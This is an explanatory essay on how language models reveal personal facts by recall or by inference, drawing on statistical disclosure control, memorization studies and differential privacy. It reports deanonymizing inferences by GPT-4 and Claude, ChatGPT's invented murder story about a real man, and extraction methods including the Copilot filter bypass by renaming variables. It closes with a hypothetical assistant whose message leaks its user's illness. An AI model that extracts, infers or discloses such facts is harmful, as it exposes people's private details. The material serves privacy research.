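# How language models disclose personal facts by inference rather than by recall

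## What disclosure means and where a personal fact in an output comes from

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes produce facts about real people. In some cases the model memorized the fact from a web page. In others the fact was never on a web page, and the model inferred it from a name, something the person wrote, or private notes someone gave it for a task.

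*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this kind of inference with an imagined complaint on a pseudonymous forum about a nasty intersection on the way to work: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". A hook turn is a right turn from the left-hand lane. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, answered that the writer came from Melbourne, explaining that drivers use hook turns particularly there. The comment doesn't name a place, so GPT-4 could not have copied the location from it.

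How much GPT-4's answer disclosed depends on the reader. The complaint about a junction was on a public forum, and any Melburnian who read it would have thought of Melbourne. A reader in Ohio probably would not have, so the answer reveals to that reader where the commenter lives. Statisticians studied similar questions in the 1970s and 1980s, when they had to decide what a table of figures shows about the people it describes. Their vocabulary applies fairly well to language models.

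### What a model draws on

A language model takes in text and continues it, and the continuation is called the output. Its developer trains it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts the training data well. The training data is a very large body of web pages, books and forum posts. Whoever uses the model supplies the context, which includes a prompt and often also documents, search results or stored notes about the user. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) points out that the context changes how the model behaves without changing the weights.

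*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes a model's weights as encoding statistical associations between pieces of text, and writes a personal fact as a triple (h, p, v) of person, property and value. The paper uses the triple for facts that a model has learned, but it also helps explain the commuter example. GPT-4's weights held an association between hook turns and Melbourne, but not the triple (this commuter, home city, Melbourne), which the model put together when it received the comment.

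### Identity, attribute and inferential disclosure

Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods that census bureaus and other statistical agencies use to publish detailed figures without revealing confidential information about the people who supplied them. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer, 2018) traces it to the agencies' practical problems and dates its rise as an academic field to the 1980s, when cheap computing raised the demand for data. Agencies release tables of counts, as well as microdata, which are files with one row per respondent and no names. According to the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a disclosure occurs when someone learns something new about another person or organisation through released data.

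Identity disclosure means linking a record or a text to a particular known person. In the handbook's example, a table of marital status by sex for a small area shows exactly one single woman, and anyone who knows her can recognize her in the table. Attribute disclosure means learning a characteristic of a particular person from the release. If the agency then publishes a table that adds working hours, the same acquaintance learns that she works fifteen hours a week or less.

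The meaning of the second term has widened. *The Risk of Disclosure for Microdata*, by the statisticians George Duncan and Diane Lambert, used it only for information that an intruder gets by linking a record to a person. Two decades later, *Glossary on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Elliot, Hundepool and colleagues, 2009) defined it as "attribution independent of identification". The wider sense suits language models better, since a model's output often contains no records to link.

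Inferential disclosure is wider still. It occurs when released statistics make it possible to determine a characteristic of someone in the total population more accurately than would be possible without them. The idea comes from the statistician Tore Dalenius, who set it out formally in 1977. The US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology reprinted his text in its *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978).

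The definition applies even if the survey never covered the person or never asked about D. The committee knew the definition was this broad when it adopted it, and warned that requiring zero disclosure in this sense would end a large proportion of all releases.

Duncan and Lambert's *Disclosure-Limited Data Dissemination* (1986) restated the definition in terms of probability. A reader has one probability distribution over the unknown value before the release and another after it. An uncertainty function U, such as the variance or the entropy, summarizes each distribution as one number. The agency can then set a minimum for the uncertainty that remains after the release, or a maximum for the knowledge gain, measured either as U before minus U after or as that difference divided by U before.

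Their example is an invented heiress, Veronica Berry Rich, whom the reader knows to be one of 224 people with estates of $10 million or more. From the published table, the reader gives her a 13.4% chance of belonging to the richest of three classes. Knowing that she also lived in the Northeast lowers that to 8.9% from the same table, so how much a release discloses depends on what its reader already knows.

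### The village table

Suppose that a health agency publishes this table about the men of one village.

| Age | Have the lung disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or younger | 9 | 151 | 160 |
| Over 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

A reader whose neighbour is a 71-year-old man from the village now knows that the neighbour has the disease, because he belongs to the group of forty men. The reader could not have found the neighbour's record, since the agency released only counts, which do not distinguish one man in the group from another.

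The 1978 federal report contains a similar table, in which all thirty recipients of a benefit in one county are black. Hundepool and colleagues call the effect group attribute disclosure and think that agencies neglect it. A well-known safeguard called k-anonymity, which requires at least k records to share each combination of identifying details, also fails to protect the villagers. Forty records share the same details, but the reader still learns the diagnosis. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer describe this gap using salaries instead of illnesses.

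Suppose one in ten men over 60 nationwide has the disease. Before seeing the table, the reader has no better estimate for the neighbour than this base rate. With the variance p(1 − p) as the uncertainty function, uncertainty falls from 0.09 before the release to 0 afterwards, a knowledge gain of 0.09.

If 36 of the 40 men in the table had the disease instead, the reader's estimate would rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The variance is 0.09 at both values, so the knowledge gain would be zero, and with this uncertainty function all three measures would give the same result as for a reader who learned nothing. The change does count under Dalenius's wording, because the estimate would move much closer to the truth for each of the 36 sick men, though further from it for the four healthy men. Judging what a release revealed about someone therefore requires both the true value and the base rate, and the reader's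 confidence is a poor substitute for either.

Some statisticians would classify the table with forty sick men as attribute disclosure and the table with thirty-six as inferential disclosure, because only the first gives certainty. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer call this a "false distinction", since every disclosure carries some chance of error. For example, a doctor may have misdiagnosed the neighbour, or the neighbour may have moved to the village after the count. The terms overlap, so a single output can fit more than one.

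In practice, agencies guard far less against inference than against identification. Elliot and colleagues give the example of released data in which income is closely correlated with home price. A stranger who looks up what someone paid for a house can then use the data to estimate that person's income. Agencies mostly don't try to prevent this, and it is still disputed whether such an inference violates anyone's privacy.

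### Who is who when the release is a model's output

Some agencies release fully synthetic microdata, which are artificial records that imitate the patterns of the real ones. This case lies between a census table and a chatbot. *RAPID* (2026) explains that because no record belongs to a real person, the risk of identity disclosure is usually low, and attention shifts to what a reader can learn about people's attributes.

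For a language model, the output corresponds to the released data, and the person the fact concerns corresponds to the respondent, although this person may never have responded to anything. Dalenius had already included people outside the survey, and the commuter in Melbourne need not appear anywhere in GPT-4's training data. The recipient, meaning whoever reads the output, replaces the intruder. The agencies' glossary defines an intruder as a data user who attempts to find something out, whereas a recipient can learn a stranger's illness from a carelessly worded summary without trying to.

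An agency can check a table before releasing it, but a model produces a new output for every prompt. In this respect, a model resembles what Hundepool and colleagues call a dynamic database, to which users send one query after another. The danger with such a database is what the answers reveal when someone combines them.

The commuter's case also shows that the model's role depends on the reader. Duncan and Lambert advise agencies to assume a user who combines all available information in the best possible way. Such a reader can infer Melbourne from the comment alone, so GPT-4's answer adds nothing. In that case the forum comment was the release, and the model is only an instrument the intruder uses. The reader in Ohio, however, needed the model's output to learn the city. Staab and colleagues base their warning on ordinary readers like this one, for whom models do cheaply and automatically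 what used to take a skilled human profiler.

The comparison with an agency is easier to make when an assistant holds private notes about its user and writes a message to an outsider. The notes correspond to the agency's confidential file and the message to its release, and the outsider sees only the message.

### Three routes to a personal fact

A model can arrive at a personal fact by recalling it from its weights, guessing it from a name and general knowledge, or inferring it from text in the context. All three use the weights, but they differ in where the evidence about the particular person lies.

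In recall, the evidence went into the weights during training. In an example from *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024), the training data contain the line "Have a good day!" followed by Alice's e-mail address, and a model that receives the greeting may continue with the address. A model can also recall a training passage by paraphrasing it. Recall is routine for well-known people, and OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that its models may have knowledge of celebrities and public figures.

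A model can guess something about a person from their name without having stored any facts about them. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) had models infer the ethnicity of American voters from their names, and they did better than the standard method, which combines surname and address. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tests whether the models could have memorized the voter files. Its author shuffled the first names and surnames of real voters within each racial category, so that none of the resulting full names matched anyone in the files. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash classified these invented people at least as accurately as the real ones. The author concedes that some of the new combinations may belong to real people elsewhere on the web, but the result is still hard to explain by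 simple recall.

The commuter example shows inference from the context. The evidence about the person is in the text the model receives at the time of use, and the weights contribute only knowledge of the world. Staab and colleagues ran the experiment on real Reddit profiles, and the best model's first answer was right up to 85% of the time. They also checked whether the models had memorized the comments and found no sign of it, apart from a few common quotations and web links. They point out that memorization can expose only what was in the training data, while inference works on any text that someone gives the model. This difference explains much of the later interest in the subject.

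In principle, a developer could separate recall from inference by deleting every document about a person and retraining the model from scratch. The model could no longer recall facts about that person. It could still guess from the name, because that guess rests on what people with similar names tend to have in common, and it could still make the inference about the commuter, because that rests on how people drive in Melbourne. Retraining a large model for one person costs far too much, so researchers look for substitutes, such as the shuffled names.

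Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, similarly distinguish the model as data store, as inference engine and as search engine. The search-engine role covers facts that a document in the context states outright. In their example, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in the code of a web page. Such a fact is copied text, even if it was hard to find, and is less puzzling than an inferred one. They also found that 92% of 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 dealt with memorized training data or with protecting chats from direct leaks. Inference, leaks by automated agents and the gathering of scattered public facts together accounted for less than 8%.

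Some disclosures need both the context and the weights. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper described, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, how Claude Opus 4.7, then a new model from Anthropic, named her as the writer of text she had never published. According to SFist (2026), 125 words of a political column were enough, although she had logged out, used incognito mode and left out any saved memory. The passage in the context supplied her style and preoccupations. The weights presumably supplied the link between that style and her name, learned from her published work. In the agencies' terms, this was an identity disclosure.

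Fame does not seem to be required. Stevens, who counts himself among the most minor of internet personalities, repeated the test in *Claude knows who you are* (2026). Claude reliably named him when he pasted in his writing, though in a separate chat it responded that it had no knowledge of him.

Sometimes nobody can tell how a model arrived at a personal fact. When a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was, it invented a story in which a court had convicted him of murdering two of his sons. Euronews (2025) reported that the story correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. According to The Decoder, it was unclear how the true details had got there. A model that makes up a family will sometimes get the number of boys right by chance. A home town is much harder to guess, which suggests that the training data contained some trace of him, but the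 output gives no way to check, since it presented true and false details with the same confidence.

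## Recall: memorized text and how it is told from reconstruction

Outsiders cannot search ChatGPT's training data for traces of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, so much of the research on recall uses models with public training data. Researchers prompt such a model and search its training data for any personal detail it outputs. A match doesn't prove recall, because the model may have put the detail together from the prompt. E-mail addresses are the easiest details to reconstruct this way, since many consist of a name and an employer.

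In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish three forms of memorization by what the prompt contains. In verbatim memorization, the prompt consists of the words that come directly before the personal detail in the training data. In associative memorization, the researcher writes the prompt and includes only the person's name or some other fact about them. In extractable memorization, the detail appears after a general request, such as one for a list of phone numbers. Other papers use "extractable" more loosely, for any string that some prompt can elicit.

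### The prefix test

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) used OpenAI's GPT-2 to test an assumption many researchers then held, that large models memorize very little because each document is used only a few times in training. They had GPT-2 generate 600,000 passages and looked for ones it gave an unusually high probability. High probability alone was a poor sign of memorization, because repetitive text is also easy to predict. It worked better to look for passages that GPT-2 gave a high probability but that zlib, a file-compression program, could not compress much. Such passages probably come from the training data.

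Of the 1,800 passages the team checked, 604 contained memorized text. Forty-six of those included the names of people from outside the news, and sixteen gave private individuals' contact details. One passage had someone's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

Some of the memorized text was random characters, which rules out guessing. One string was 87 characters long and appeared in a single document, which repeated it ten times. GPT-2 also combined text from unrelated pages. In one output, it described a real murder from 2013 but named a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the killer. ChatGPT's story about Holmen similarly mixed true and false details.

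Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, started from the training data instead. Their prefix test removes the last fifty tokens (words or word fragments) from a training passage and gives the model the rest, called the prefix. The model continues the prefix with the most probable token at each step, and the passage counts as memorized only if all fifty tokens match the originals. To test for an e-mail address, a researcher uses the words before it as the prefix.

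The team ran the test on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text. The largest model, with 6 billion weights, completed 33% of the passages when given a prefix of 50 tokens and 65% when given 450. Larger models completed more passages than smaller ones, and all of them did better on passages repeated often in the Pile. The team deliberately included many such passages in the sample, so these percentages are much higher than they would be for the Pile as a whole. The largest model memorized at least 1% of the full collection.

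Fifty matching tokens are usually too many for a lucky guess. To check, the team gave the same prefixes to GPT-2, which had been trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them correctly, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of what it completed was number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. The 6% is a rough estimate of how often a model can complete a passage it hasn't memorized. Retraining GPT-Neo without the passages would give a more exact figure but would be far too expensive.

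### Near copies

The prefix test counts only exact matches, and some filters against copied output have the same limitation. In 2022 GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had a setting that blocked suggestions if they matched public code for about 150 characters. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) prompted Copilot with the start of a well-known function from the video game Quake, and the filter blocked the rest. When they gave the variables French names, Copilot completed the function with French names too, and the filter let it through.

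The team also built a stricter filter for GPT-Neo. It blocks any token that would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data, so the model has to choose another. The models often produced a near copy anyway, with "&" in place of "and", a misspelled word or different spacing. In a separate test without the filter, counting near copies as memorized raised the total, in the worst case to twice the number of exact copies. The team concedes that its cut-off for a near copy is rough and may count too many or too few.

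Such filters suit long passages better than personal facts, because a phone number is much shorter than 150 characters and a model can put it into a new sentence.

A near copy still has a source. Anyone who finds the original Quake function can compare it with the French version and see that the two match line by line. Software can make a similar comparison by counting how many characters it must change to turn one text into the other, a method that *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023) describes as approximate matching. For a looser paraphrase, a person can still compare the facts in the two texts. When GPT-4 inferred that the commuter lived in Melbourne, no document stated the commuter's home city, so this kind of search would have found nothing.

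### Addresses that a model can guess

An output can also match the training data exactly without being recalled from it. Suppose Maria Lindqvist works for the company Norholm (both invented), where every email address has the form firstname.lastname. A model given her name and her employer's can write maria.lindqvist@norholm.example. If this address is in the training data, the prefix test counts it as memorized, even though anyone who has seen a colleague's address could have written it.

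Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, faced this problem with e-mails from the energy company Enron. The Pile includes more than 600,000 of them. The researchers excluded all enron.com addresses because most follow the same pattern as Maria's, and a model can easily produce them from a name. That left 3,238 addresses at other organizations.

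Researchers distinguished memorization, which they tested by prompting a model with the original text before an email address, from association, which they tested by prompting it with the owner's name. Given the 200 tokens before each address, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion weights produced 285 of the addresses, or 8.8%. When the prompt only asked for a named person's address, the model produced one correct address. The researchers concluded that the risk to any particular person was low. An outsider who has the text before an address can usually read the address too.

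Many of the 285 addresses could also have been guesses. The authors listed 28 common ways of building an address from a name. Only 42 of the 285 fitted none of them, and those are hard to explain without recall.

Another comparison tested the model on e-mail addresses from its training data and on an equally large set it had never seen. When the prompt imitated the header of a forwarded e-mail, the model got 1.24% of the training addresses right and 0.19% of the unseen ones. Most of its correct answers for the training addresses therefore depended on something it had learned about those particular addresses.

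When the prompt also gave the names and addresses of five other people at the same organization, the model's accuracy rose to 37%, but a simple rule that copied the most common format among the five examples reached 47%. That 47% is an imputation baseline, the accuracy someone can reach from general patterns without using the model. Since the model did worse than the baseline, its 37% is no evidence that it had stored the addresses.

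Shao, Huang and colleagues (2023) repeated the name-based tests on models with up to 20 billion weights in *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models*. With the imitation header, the largest model produced 109 of 3,294 addresses, about 3.3%. For 40 of those 109, the training data contained that exact sequence of header, name and address. A prompt containing only a name can therefore still trigger verbatim recall, and the researchers accept that association may always rest on some memorization.

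### Measuring how much the prompt gives away

Luo and colleagues therefore measure how much of the answer is already in the prompt. They convert both to lower case, remove punctuation and spaces, and find the longest unbroken run of characters that the two have in common. The overlap is the length of this run divided by the length of the target:

overlap = length of the longest common substring / length of the target

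For an e-mail address, the part before the @ sign and the domain, without its ending, are compared separately. The overlap is the number of matching characters in both parts divided by their combined length.

Maria's address has 14 letters before the @ sign and 7 in "norholm". Suppose the prompt is "name: Maria Lindqvist, email:". The prompt contains all 14 letters of her name, but the longest run it shares with "norholm" is a single letter. The overlap is (14 + 1) / 21, or 0.71. The table compares this with two other cases.

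| Address | Prompt contains | Matching characters | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| maria.lindqvist@norholm.example | her name | 14 + 1 of 21 | 0.71 |
| maria.lindqvist@norholm.example | her name and "Norholm" | 14 + 7 of 21 | 1.00 |
| mlharbour72@norholm.example | her name | 2 + 1 of 18 | 0.17 |

If a model produces mlharbour72 from Maria's name, it has almost certainly stored the address. The restricted hit rate, HR(τ), is meant to isolate such cases. It is the share of examples with overlap below a threshold τ that are exact hits. With τ at 0.5, only the last row of the table would count.

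The study applied this measure to three multilingual models: mGPT2, with 560 million weights, and two versions of mGPT3, with 1.3 billion and 13 billion. All three were trained on mC4, a public collection of web text. The study searched mC4 for passages in 32 languages that contained a name, an e-mail address and a phone number, and used the 100 tokens before each address or number as the prefix.

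The largest model, mGPT3-13B, reproduced 527 e-mail addresses, or 1.08%. The average overlap was 0.90 for these hits and 0.50 for the misses. Below an overlap of 0.5, the hit rate was close to zero in every language. The difference in average overlap is more informative, because the overall hit rate was only about 1%.

The model had 118 hits for phone numbers, with an average overlap of 0.85, compared with 0.18 for the misses. Half of the hits were in French, where the data contained many near-duplicate numbers. A manual check of the hits showed that the prompt often already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number that differed from the phone number by one or two digits.

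A few hits survived the control, including a Belarusian e-mail address with no overlap, an English phone number with an overlap of 0.20 and a Swedish one with 0.33.

When prompted with a name, mGPT3-13B produced 172 correct e-mail addresses, a rate of 0.06%. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the owner's name. Only three of the 172 also appeared in the prefix test, which prompted the model with the original text. If the model had memorized these addresses, that test should have produced many more of them, since longer prefixes generally elicit more memorized text.

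The best evidence that the models were guessing comes from 16,826 examples collected in the same way but with addresses that were not in the training data. The models produced some of these addresses too. At each level of overlap, the hit rate was nearly the same whether or not the addresses were in the training data, so having seen an address apparently made little difference.

General requests also produced little. Of the e-mail addresses that mGPT3-13B listed, 0.29% were real, and the lists often contained generic addresses that began with "info" or "service". The rate for phone numbers was almost the same, but the model wrote so many that 2,074 of them were real. The authors consider this negligible. Some of the phone number matches may be due to chance, since an invented number of the right length will sometimes belong to somebody.

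### Membership inference

Researchers can also use membership inference, which tests whether a particular text was in the training data without examining what the model generates. Most methods rely on a model giving higher probability to text it has seen. Some text is easy to predict even if the model hasn't seen it, so the methods usually compare the probability with a reference, such as the text's compressed size under zlib, another model's probability for the same text, or the same model's probability for slightly altered versions.

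Luo and colleagues tested eight methods for detecting whether a passage was in a model's training data. They used passages containing e-mail addresses, half from the training data and half from elsewhere, and scored each method by how often it ranked a training passage above an outside one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nearly all scores for mGPT3-13B lay between 0.5 and 0.6. When the researchers allowed false alarms on 1% of the outside passages, the methods flagged 1.3% to 1.7% of the training passages, hardly more than the 1% expected from random guessing.

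The probabilities have the same weakness as the hits. In the paper's tests, the model gave the correct address a higher probability when the overlap was higher, whether or not the address was in the training data. A high probability may therefore show only that the prompt made the address easy to guess. Even a reliable membership test would not show whether the model recalled Maria's address, since it can have seen the address in training and still construct it from her name.

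### Limits of the overlap test and evidence from larger models

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated the privacy risk. Their comparison with unseen addresses supports this conclusion well for addresses built from names, at least in the models they tested. It is less clear how far it extends to other models and other personal details.

A hit with low overlap is not always recall, because overlap measures spelling and misses cues of meaning. If a prompt gives Maria's name in Cyrillic script, it shares no letters with her address, but a model that can transliterate the name can still write the address. This may explain the Belarusian hit with zero overlap. Similarly, a prompt that mentions a city makes the area code of a phone number easy to guess without containing any of its digits.

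The measure can also overstate the prompt's contribution. If Maria used Gmail, the prompt with only her name would have an overlap of 0.95, because "email" and "gmail" share four letters. The prompt would score that high even if the model chose Gmail because so many people use it. High overlap also doesn't rule out recall, since a model can memorize an address that it could have guessed.

The prefix test showed a smaller difference when repeated on GPT-J, an English model with 6 billion weights, using the Enron e-mails. The average overlap was 0.77 for hits and 0.55 for misses. The 42 addresses that Huang and colleagues could not match to any common pattern, 1.3% of those tested, also came from Enron. Repetition may explain part of the contrast with mC4. Half of the addresses that GPT-Neo recalled after a 200-token prefix occurred at least 30 times in the Enron data, while the median for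 all the addresses was 6.

All these models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and larger models memorize more. Memorization also depends on a model's generation. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that small models from Meta's Llama 3 series memorize about as much of the tested books as medium-sized models from the first two Llama series.

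*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting nearly the whole text of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A short prompt contains too few cues for a model to reconstruct an entire novel, so the result shows that a large commercial model can memorize and reproduce long texts. The researchers tried only fourteen books and do not generalize from them. The web also contains many copies and quotations of famous novels, whereas a private person's phone number may appear on a single page.

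*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The team took English web passages that led up to an e-mail address, phone number or Twitter handle and translated them into Italian, Spanish, French and German. When given the translations, models with up to 7 billion weights still produced some of the details. The team searched the web for a sample of the translations and found no sign that they had been online before, so the models had probably never seen those exact words.

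However, translations usually leave names unchanged, and an exact match counts as a success even if the name makes the address easy to guess. Success in another language therefore does not by itself prove recall. The team also found that success dropped sharply when they paraphrased a passage, even in English. If the paraphrases kept the names, this drop is hard to explain by guessing from names and suggests that the models remembered the original passage. These models are also far smaller than the leading ones, and there is still little comparable evidence on personal data from the largest models.

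Luo and colleagues also left out fine-tuning, in which a developer further trains a finished model on a smaller set of texts, such as a company's own documents. Mireshghallah and Li think the threat from recall of rarely repeated web text is overrated, but they take fine-tuning more seriously because it goes over a small set of texts several times, and those are the last texts the model is trained on.

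Fine-tuning also makes recall easier to test, because researchers can question the model before and after. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) fine-tuned models on text in which each e-mail address occurred exactly once, after checking that the original models did not already produce those addresses. This check rules out addresses that a model could guess before fine-tuning, but the model could still learn a company's address format from some employees' addresses and use it to construct another's. To test for that, researchers would also need to ask for the address of an employee who does not appear in the fine-tuning data.

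## When an inference about a person counts as a disclosure

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its staff's e-mails, and the model then writes the correct address of someone who joined later. Under Dalenius's definition, this is an inferential disclosure because the address is easier to determine with the model than without it. Many computer scientists would disagree, since the model never had any data about the new employee. This disagreement is older than language models, and it affects which of a model's correct guesses about people are worth preventing.

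### The smoker and the voter

In April 2021 the US Census Bureau published trial data from a new system for the 2020 census that adds random noise to its figures. In a working paper on redistricting, Kenny and colleagues used these data to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate as those made with the 2010 census data, and the paper concluded that the new system may not protect everyone's privacy.

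Ten experts on privacy and cryptography replied. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer.
2. Anyone who learns that Mr S, aged 40, smokes can conclude that he has a raised risk of cancer.
3. Researchers made this discovery before Mr S was born, so it cannot have come from his data.
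4. An inference that does not depend on a person's own data does not violate that person's privacy.
5. Predicting ethnicity from surname and address is the same kind of inference. It applies a pattern in the population to whatever name and address someone enters, and a voter who moves across the country may get a different prediction.
6. Accurate predictions are therefore no evidence that the census data compromised anyone's privacy.

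The argument relies mainly on the claim that an inference can violate a person's privacy only if it depends on that person's own data. The experts defend this claim by pointing out that the opposite view would "define science to be a privacy attack". That is a good reason not to treat every inference about a person as a violation, but a weaker reason to accept all of them, including one that reveals a person's illness to an employer.

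Unlike Mr S, most of the voters presumably took part in the 2010 census, so the predictions may depend slightly on their own answers. The argument still holds if the noise keeps any one person's answers from changing the published figures much.

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same conclusion about smokers but distinguishes privacy from confidentiality. Privacy is a person's ability to control access to information about themselves. Confidentiality is an organization's ability to prevent disclosure of the information it has collected. Kifer and colleagues note that computer scientists often write "privacy" when they mean confidentiality. The argument about Mr S is hard to dispute as a claim about confidentiality, because the researchers never had his data, but it is more doubtful as a claim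 about privacy, because he cannot control what strangers conclude about his health.

### A fact about someone who is not in the data

Cynthia Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that a useful database cannot achieve zero disclosure, in Dalenius's sense, because its readers may have other information.

Her example concerns the height of Terry Gross, an American radio host. Suppose that a person's exact height is sensitive, and that a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman learns little from this alone, but can use the database to work out her exact height. This is true whether or not Gross is in the database.

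*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) gives a fuller version of the proof. Its main idea also works with a single yes-or-no secret. Suppose a hospital is about to publish its number of patients, and no outsider can guess whether the number is odd or even. An insider tells a reader that the reader's neighbour has diabetes if the number is odd and doesn't if it is even. The reader learns nothing from this hint until the hospital publishes the number, and then knows whether the neighbour has diabetes. Only a release that teaches its readers nothing new is safe from such hints. For longer secrets, the insider needs a release with more unpredictable content. The proof also covers releases with added noise, as long as most of the useful content survives.

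Dwork and Naor concede that their adversary is "arguably contrived", and they don't want agencies to give up on limiting disclosure. Insiders rarely hand out such hints, but with a language model an ordinary remark can have the same effect. GPT-4 inferred the commuter's city by combining the complaint about a hook turn, which meant little to the reader in Ohio, with its knowledge of Melbourne's roads, which reveals nothing about any particular driver.

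### What differential privacy limits

Dwork's alternative compares two versions of the same release, one with a person's data and one without. A randomized procedure K gives ε-differential privacy if, for all data sets D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one person's record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

D₁ and D₂ can swap places, so the limit applies in both directions. The smaller ε is, the less any one person's record can change the probability of an output.

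With ε = 1, including a person's data can change the probability of an outcome by at most a factor of exp(ε), or about 2.72. Suppose an insurer consults the output before deciding whether to cover Terry Gross, and would refuse her with a probability of 10% if her data were absent. With her data included, that probability must be between 3.7% and 27%. The insurer may still refuse her because of what it learns about people like her.

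The procedure has to be random because an exact count can reveal a fact about one person. In an example from Kifer and colleagues, the exact count of women aged 52 is 523 with a woman called Jessie and 522 without her. An observer who knows about the other 522 learns Jessie's age from the count. If the agency adds random noise, it may publish 523, 522 or some other number whether or not Jessie is counted, so the observer can no longer be sure.

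Randomized response, an old survey technique, works in a similar way. The blog post *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* describes a version in which each participant secretly flips a coin before answering whether they took illegal drugs in the past week. If it lands heads, they tell the truth. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. A drug user answers yes with a probability of 75%, and anyone else with a probability of 25%. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If 400 of 1,000 participants answer yes, the researcher can still estimate that about 30% of all participants took drugs. About 250 of the yes answers came from the second coin, which leaves 150 from the roughly 500 people who told the truth.

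The definition also limits how far an output can change a reader's belief. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' rule, a reader who sees an output multiplies these odds by the output's probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Differential privacy keeps this ratio between exp(−ε) and exp(ε). If a reader knows everyone else's record and thinks there is a 50% chance that Jessie's record shows an illness, an output with ε = 1 can lower that estimate to 27% at least or raise it to 73% at most. Larger values of ε protect much less. Ted calculates that with ε = 5, a suspicion of 10% can become 94%.

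### From 2% to 20% to 95%

Suppose an observer wonders whether Anna, a foundry worker, has a lung disease that affects 2% of adults. A health agency publishes a study that includes her. Without her record, the study would still have shown that one in five foundry workers has the disease, and the observer would have put her chance of having it at 20%. The published study also contains a table by age, sex and town. One row describes a single foundry worker who matches Anna and has the disease. The observer is now 95% sure that Anna is ill, allowing for a small chance that the row describes someone else.

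| What the observer has seen | Probability that Anna is ill | Odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate | 2% | 1 to 49 | |
| A release made without her record | 20% | 1 to 4 | 12.25 |
| The actual release | 95% | 19 to 1 | 76 |

The rise from 2% to 20% reflects general knowledge about foundry workers, while the rise from 20% to 95% depends on Anna's own record. Dalenius's definition compares the observer's belief before and after the release, so it counts the whole change from 2% to 95%. Kifer and colleagues call this a prior-to-posterior comparison. They prefer a posterior-to-posterior comparison, which compares what the observer concludes from the actual release with what the observer would have concluded if the agency had first removed Anna's record. Under that comparison, only the change from 20% to 95% counts against the agency.

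Differential privacy limits only the part of the inference that depends on her record. If the observer already knows the 20% figure, including her record in a release with ε = 1 could raise the probability to at most about 40%, since the odds can grow from 1:4 to no more than 2.72:4. ε would have to be at least 4.3 to allow a rise to 95%. No value of ε would prevent the observer from learning that foundry workers often have the disease if the agency publishes that finding accurately.

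Both comparisons remain in use. *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2024) starts from Dalenius's definition and analyses differential privacy with a prior-to-posterior comparison. *Coupled-Worlds Privacy* (Bassily, Groce and colleagues, 2013) uses a posterior-to-posterior comparison but allows different choices of what to remove. For example, when several schools contribute records to a study, the comparison can remove a pupil's whole school. This is useful if a school wants to know what readers could have learned about its pupils if it had not taken part. The choice of what to remove matters for language models too, because a person's relatives and colleagues may also have written about that person.

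### When the person's text is in the context

Suppose that Anna has an AI assistant with access to her private notes, and that the model behind it never saw a document about her in training. The assistant writes to a conference organizer who doesn't know her. Without access to the notes, it would mention only that she works in a foundry, and a well-informed organizer would put the probability that she has the disease at 20%. The actual message adds that she can't attend on Tuesday mornings because of her breathing exercises at the hospital, which raises the organizer's estimate to 95%.

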